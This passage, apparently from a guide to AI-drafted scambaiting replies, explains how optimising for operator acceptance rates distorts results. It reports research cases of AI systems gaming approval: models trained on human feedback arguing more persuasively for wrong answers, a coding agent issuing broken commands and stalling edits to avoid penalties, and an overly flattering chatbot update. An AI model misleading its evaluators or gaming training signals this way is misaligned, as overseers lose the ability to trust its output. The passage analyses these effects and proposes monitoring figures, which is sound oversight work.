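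Half of the suggestions were bad, far more than a decent model would produce. If only one in ten had been bad and students had still accepted good and bad suggestions at the same rates, asking for reasons would have raised the overall acceptance rate by about two percentage points, while students let through far fewer errors.

Tao and colleagues can't tell whether giving reasons helped in itself or only because students spent longer on each decision. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted bad suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every bad one with the same few words. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it was factually wrong. Others rejected it because it contradicted their argument, so they might have accepted an invented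 theory that supported it.

Students who did not accept everything took a median of 297 seconds to decide on the eight suggestions when they wrote reasons and 120 seconds when they did not, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that pace, explaining all 81 drafts would take an operator about half an hour a day. It makes more sense to ask for reasons on a small random sample and on drafts where a mistake could do serious harm, such as the first request for an account number. The question has to appear before the operator decides, and it should apply to acceptances as well as edits. A specific question, such as "Which of his questions does this answer?", is harder to answer with "looks fine".

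## What happens when acceptance becomes a target

A team with a reliable acceptance rate will want to use it to make decisions. It may keep the prompt whose drafts operators change least, train a model on the drafts they accepted, or stop reviewing once the rate looks high enough. Each of these decisions makes the rate less trustworthy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it.

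GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *Research* (2022) found that acceptance rate was more closely tied to how productive developers felt than any other usage measure was. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realised that maximising acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise for other measures too, such as how many of the suggested characters stay in the code.

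### Choosing prompts by their acceptance rate

Suppose a team tries two prompts for Margaret. One produces plain drafts, such as "Could you please provide the bank account details where I should send the fee?" The other asks the model for personal detail and produces drafts like "My branch closed in March, so Ruth will have to drive me into town. Which bank are you with?" Choosing between them by acceptance could go like this:

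1. The operator looks for something to object to. In the plain draft she only has to decide whether it is time to ask for the account. In the detailed one she also has to check that Margaret has a friend called Ruth, that her branch has closed and that she doesn't drive.
2. If the operator has a one-in-ten chance of objecting to each item, she accepts 90 percent of the plain drafts and 66 percent (0.9⁴) of the detailed ones.
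3. The team keeps the plain prompt, without having looked at how fraudsters answered either.
4. The next round of testing starts from the plain prompt, and a version with even less detail wins.
5. After several rounds, operators see the same few sentences all day and approve them quickly because they have approved them before.

People also tend to prefer familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) both cite earlier research that attributes part of the sameness of model writing to this preference. Raters of training examples favour familiar text, so the trained model produces more of it. The team also learns little from approval of a bland message. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people rate greetings and routine exchanges because the task requires it, not because they have a preference.

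A familiar reply can still be good, since real victims also write ordinary sentences. Selecting drafts by acceptance probably helps at first, when it removes those that contradict the thread or use the formal style of a bank's website. It becomes a problem once most drafts are usable and the remaining differences in acceptance come from how much the operator has to check.

Luck also inflates the winning prompt's acceptance rate. If a team tests ten equally good prompts and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points, the highest measured rate will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on new conversations removes this bias. The team also needs the winner's disclosure rate and a measure of how often its messages repeat one another to tell whether it is merely bland.

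### Repetition in the five-month deployment

The plain request for account details appeared in many of the deployment's threads. Siadati and colleagues list it among the defending side's most repeated phrases, along with "let me know where to send the money". In the defending side's average message, 58.5 percent of four-word sequences had appeared in an earlier message from the same side. For fraudsters, who often work from scripts, the figure was 46 percent.

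The share of two-word sequences that were new was lower when operators could edit (0.122) than when they could not (0.174). Siadati and colleagues suggest that human involvement favours consistency over novelty. But the two figures, weighted by the number of messages in each mode, average 0.158, the published figure for all 18,797 messages. Both figures therefore include the fraudsters' own messages, which make up about half of the total. A run of fraudsters using the same script, or the growth of the archive, could have lowered the share in the editing weeks regardless of what operators did.

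The defending side repeated itself a lot in the deployment. This doesn't show that operators' approval caused the repetition, because the paper doesn't mention anyone choosing prompts based on acceptance. Opening messages, which operators could not edit, were the most repetitive, and only 7.5% of their two-word sequences were new. Siadati and colleagues also don't compare disclosure rates in conversations with and without the repeated phrases, so it is unknown whether any fraudster noticed.

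A team can get a clearer figure by leaving out opening messages and any messages from fraudsters. Software then checks whether each remaining message shares a run of eight words with any of the last 1,000 messages the team sent in other conversations. Always comparing against the same number of messages keeps the result from changing just because the archive grows.

### What a fraudster can learn by comparing conversations

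The model by Satyam and colleagues helps explain why repetition could matter. Its simulated fraudster sees each message as normal, ambiguous or suspicious, and updates his confidence that he is writing to a real victim. Before any adjustment for what the message does, a victim's messages look suspicious 5 percent of the time and a baiter's 30 percent. If his confidence starts at 0.70, one suspicious message lowers it to 0.28, while a normal one raises it to 0.89.

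In this model, asking where to send the money makes a message look less suspicious, because a cooperative victim would ask too. Margaret's request wouldn't alarm a fraudster who sees it once, but it might alarm a gang that compares conversations. The table below illustrates this by applying the same updating rule to a case outside the model. It assumes that 1 percent of real victims' messages contain a particular sentence and that the gang has learned how often baiters use it.

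| Baiters' messages containing the sentence | Fraudster's confidence after reading it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.10 |

The sentence is equally polite in every row. It becomes a giveaway only because the team keeps sending it.

In the simulation, every fraudster judges his conversations alone. Satyam and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real operations often share infrastructure and knowledge. They did test a fraudster who gets better at telling baiters from victims. In their baseline setting, baiters who probed for account details exposed an account in 22.9 percent of conversations, and cautious baiters who never probed did so in 9.9 percent. A modest improvement in the fraudster's detection raised the share of suspicious-looking baiter messages, before the same adjustment, from 30 to 47.5 percent. The probing baiters' rate fell to 9.7 percent,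 while the cautious baiters' rate hardly changed, at 9.4 percent.

If real fraudsters behave similarly, a team that drifts towards safe replies could lose more than half of its disclosures when fraudsters are easy to fool, and almost none when they are alert. The team cannot tell from its acceptance rate which kind of fraudster it is facing.

Making the baiters' messages more like real victims' had a larger effect than caution. At the highest setting tested, it raised the disclosure rate from 22.9 to 51.8 percent. When the fraudster's detection also improved to the middle of its scale, the rate was 36.7 percent, compared with 11.7 percent without the better imitation. These results all come from simulations with assumed probabilities, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

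### Training a model on accepted drafts

Training optimizes for acceptance more strongly than choosing among prompts does, because it can change what the model writes rather than only select from what the model already writes.

The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its suggestion model directly on what programmers accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the scoring. The model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it stays silent. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, its expected score is

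0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 percent. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The gain was in fewer interruptions, which is what Cursor wanted.

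A separate filter can have the same effect. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a filter that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether a programmer will accept it. Its predictions were right 92 percent of the time on a balanced set of examples.

A scambaiter has to answer the fraudster even when the model offers no draft. If the software lets the model skip difficult messages, operators will write those replies by hand, and the acceptance rate will rise even though the drafts are no better. Measuring the share of fraudsters' messages that get a draft would reveal the skipping.

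Models can find less obvious ways to avoid rejection. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two that Cursor's coding agent found in 2026. The team at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The team noticed this second behaviour by monitoring how often the agent made edits.

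Margaret's model could learn the same habit. Operators are unlikely to reject a draft that asks the fraudster how his week has been, but they might reject one that asks for his account too early. A model trained on acceptance could chat pleasantly for weeks without asking for the account. The team should track how many answered conversations reach that request within, say, ten messages. It should also keep replaced and abandoned drafts in the training data as rejections, or the model may learn to write drafts that operators replace or abandon, since those would not count against it.

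#### Faults that operators don't notice

Accepted drafts also include faults that operators missed. In the invented month used earlier, operators reviewed 1,000 drafts and caught 60 of the 100 faulty ones. Suppose that training on their decisions removes the kinds of fault they catch but none of the kinds they miss. The next 1,000 drafts then contain 960 sound ones and 40 faulty ones. If operators accept sound drafts as often as before, the acceptance rate rises from 70 to 74 percent, but they still send 40 faulty messages.

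Planted faults won't detect this if the team keeps planting the kinds that operators already catch. New faults should copy mistakes that were only found later, for example in a second review or when a fraudster pointed out a contradiction.

#### The experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on training for approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually involves training a second model to predict people's ratings, then training the main model to get high predicted ratings. The researchers used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers scored the programs on whether they passed the two simplest tests, which stood in for the quick checks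 people make.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, on 250 problems per task.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model trained on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
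| Questions, scored by a model of general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect errors becoming rarer or harder to avoid. The evaluators weren't careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

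Later work has cast doubt on how general this is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The scoring model never saw the passage. When they corrected this for the general-preference setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers reply that such cuts are common in training software and that they hid the passage to imitate people who have no time to check it.

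The criticism is convincing for ordinary training, where a model that can learn to be right gains less from learning to be persuasive. But a scambaiting team's situation resembles the flawed experiment more than the corrected one. The operator approves a draft without knowing how the fraudster will respond, much as the scoring model approved arguments without seeing the passage. A model trained only on her approval learns nothing about fraudsters that she doesn't already know. Adding disclosures to the training score would help, although they are rare and arrive late.

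Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for people's reactions has caused problems in released products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

### Deciding that review can stop

Even with a 70 percent acceptance rate, most conversations could need an operator, because each one takes several messages. If each draft has a 70 percent chance of needing no edit and a conversation takes seven drafts, the chance that none of them needs an edit is 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent.

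Faults accumulate in the same way. If 4 percent of the messages sent are faulty, as in the invented month, the chance that seven messages include at least one fault is 1 − 0.96⁷, or about 25 percent. Without review, all 100 faulty drafts would go out, and the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent.

These calculations assume that the drafts in a conversation are independent, but they are not, because a difficult fraudster or a muddled persona leads to several bad drafts in the same conversation. The last column of the table accounts for this clustering using a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) with a correlation of 0.2.

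| Conversations of seven messages | Independent drafts | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Need no edits | 8% | 23% |
| Contain a fault, with review | 25% | 16% |
| Contain a fault, without review | 52% | 37% |

The results are better with clustering, but most conversations still need an edit, and stopping review still more than doubles the share of conversations with a fault.

#### The case for stopping anyway

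Many edits may be cosmetic. If most of the 30 percent of drafts that operators change would have worked just as well unchanged, the 8 percent figure wrongly treats conversations as needing help when they didn't. The five-month deployment offers some support for this, since it provides no evidence that editing raised the disclosure rate.

However, an operator still read every message for safety in the weeks without editing. The deployment therefore provides evidence about whether operators need to edit, but deciding whether they can stop reading requires different evidence.

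The team can run the randomised trial of whole conversations described earlier to decide about editing. Reason codes give a quicker hint. Reducing edits would lose little if 25 of the 30 edits per 100 drafts are marked as a preference for other wording, but a lot if half of them correct contradictions with the thread.

To decide whether operators should read drafts, the team needs to know how often they stop one that would have done harm, such as the request for a dentist's bank details. These drafts are too rare for a trial of disclosures to measure. If operators read *n* drafts and find no harmful ones, the team can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts are harmful would therefore take 3,000 drafts with no harmful ones found. If operators catch only 60 percent of harmful drafts, it would take 5,000, or about two months at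 81 drafts a day.

Stopping review may save a small operation little time. At 40 seconds per draft, reviewing 81 drafts a day takes 54 minutes. An operation with thousands of conversations would save far more time but would also send far more unread mistakes. A sensible compromise is to stop reviewing routine small talk first and keep reviewing the first request for an account and anything sent to a person who might not be a fraudster.

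Using the acceptance rate to decide when to end review can also distort that rate. If a manager announces that review will end when acceptance reaches 90 percent, operators who find the work tedious have a reason to send drafts unchanged, and operators who fear for their jobs have a reason to edit them. The team should instead base the threshold on harmful drafts and missed faults, and have somebody outside the operation check a random sample. The sampling has to continue after review stops, because a new prompt or a new kind of scam can make the old figures useless.

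### Figures to report beside the acceptance rate

A team can catch most of these problems by tracking four other figures. The numbers below are invented and describe a team that works at the pace of the editing weeks and plants two faults a day.

| Figure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 82% |
| Disclosure rate among answered conversations | 32% | 31% |
| Planted faults caught | 60% | 45% |
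| Messages that share eight words with another conversation | 12% | 27% |
| Fraudsters' messages for which the model produced a draft | 98% | 97% |

A rising acceptance rate is a warning sign when disclosures stay flat or fall, or when operators catch the same share of planted faults or fewer. Here the disclosure rate is flat, since its one-point drop is well within the margin of about 4 points for a difference between quarters. The share of planted faults caught fell by 15 points, which is more than its margin of about 10 points. The model is not skipping difficult messages, because it still produced a draft for nearly all of them. Most likely, the drafts have become more alike and operators have stopped reading them closely.

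A flat disclosure rate would be less worrying if operators still caught 60 percent of the planted faults and repetition had not increased. The drafts might then only be saving operators some typing. Disclosures can also fall because fraudsters have grown warier. But if operators catch fewer planted faults, the team should stop choosing prompts by acceptance, exclude that quarter's accepted drafts from any training data, and have a second operator review a sample of those drafts.
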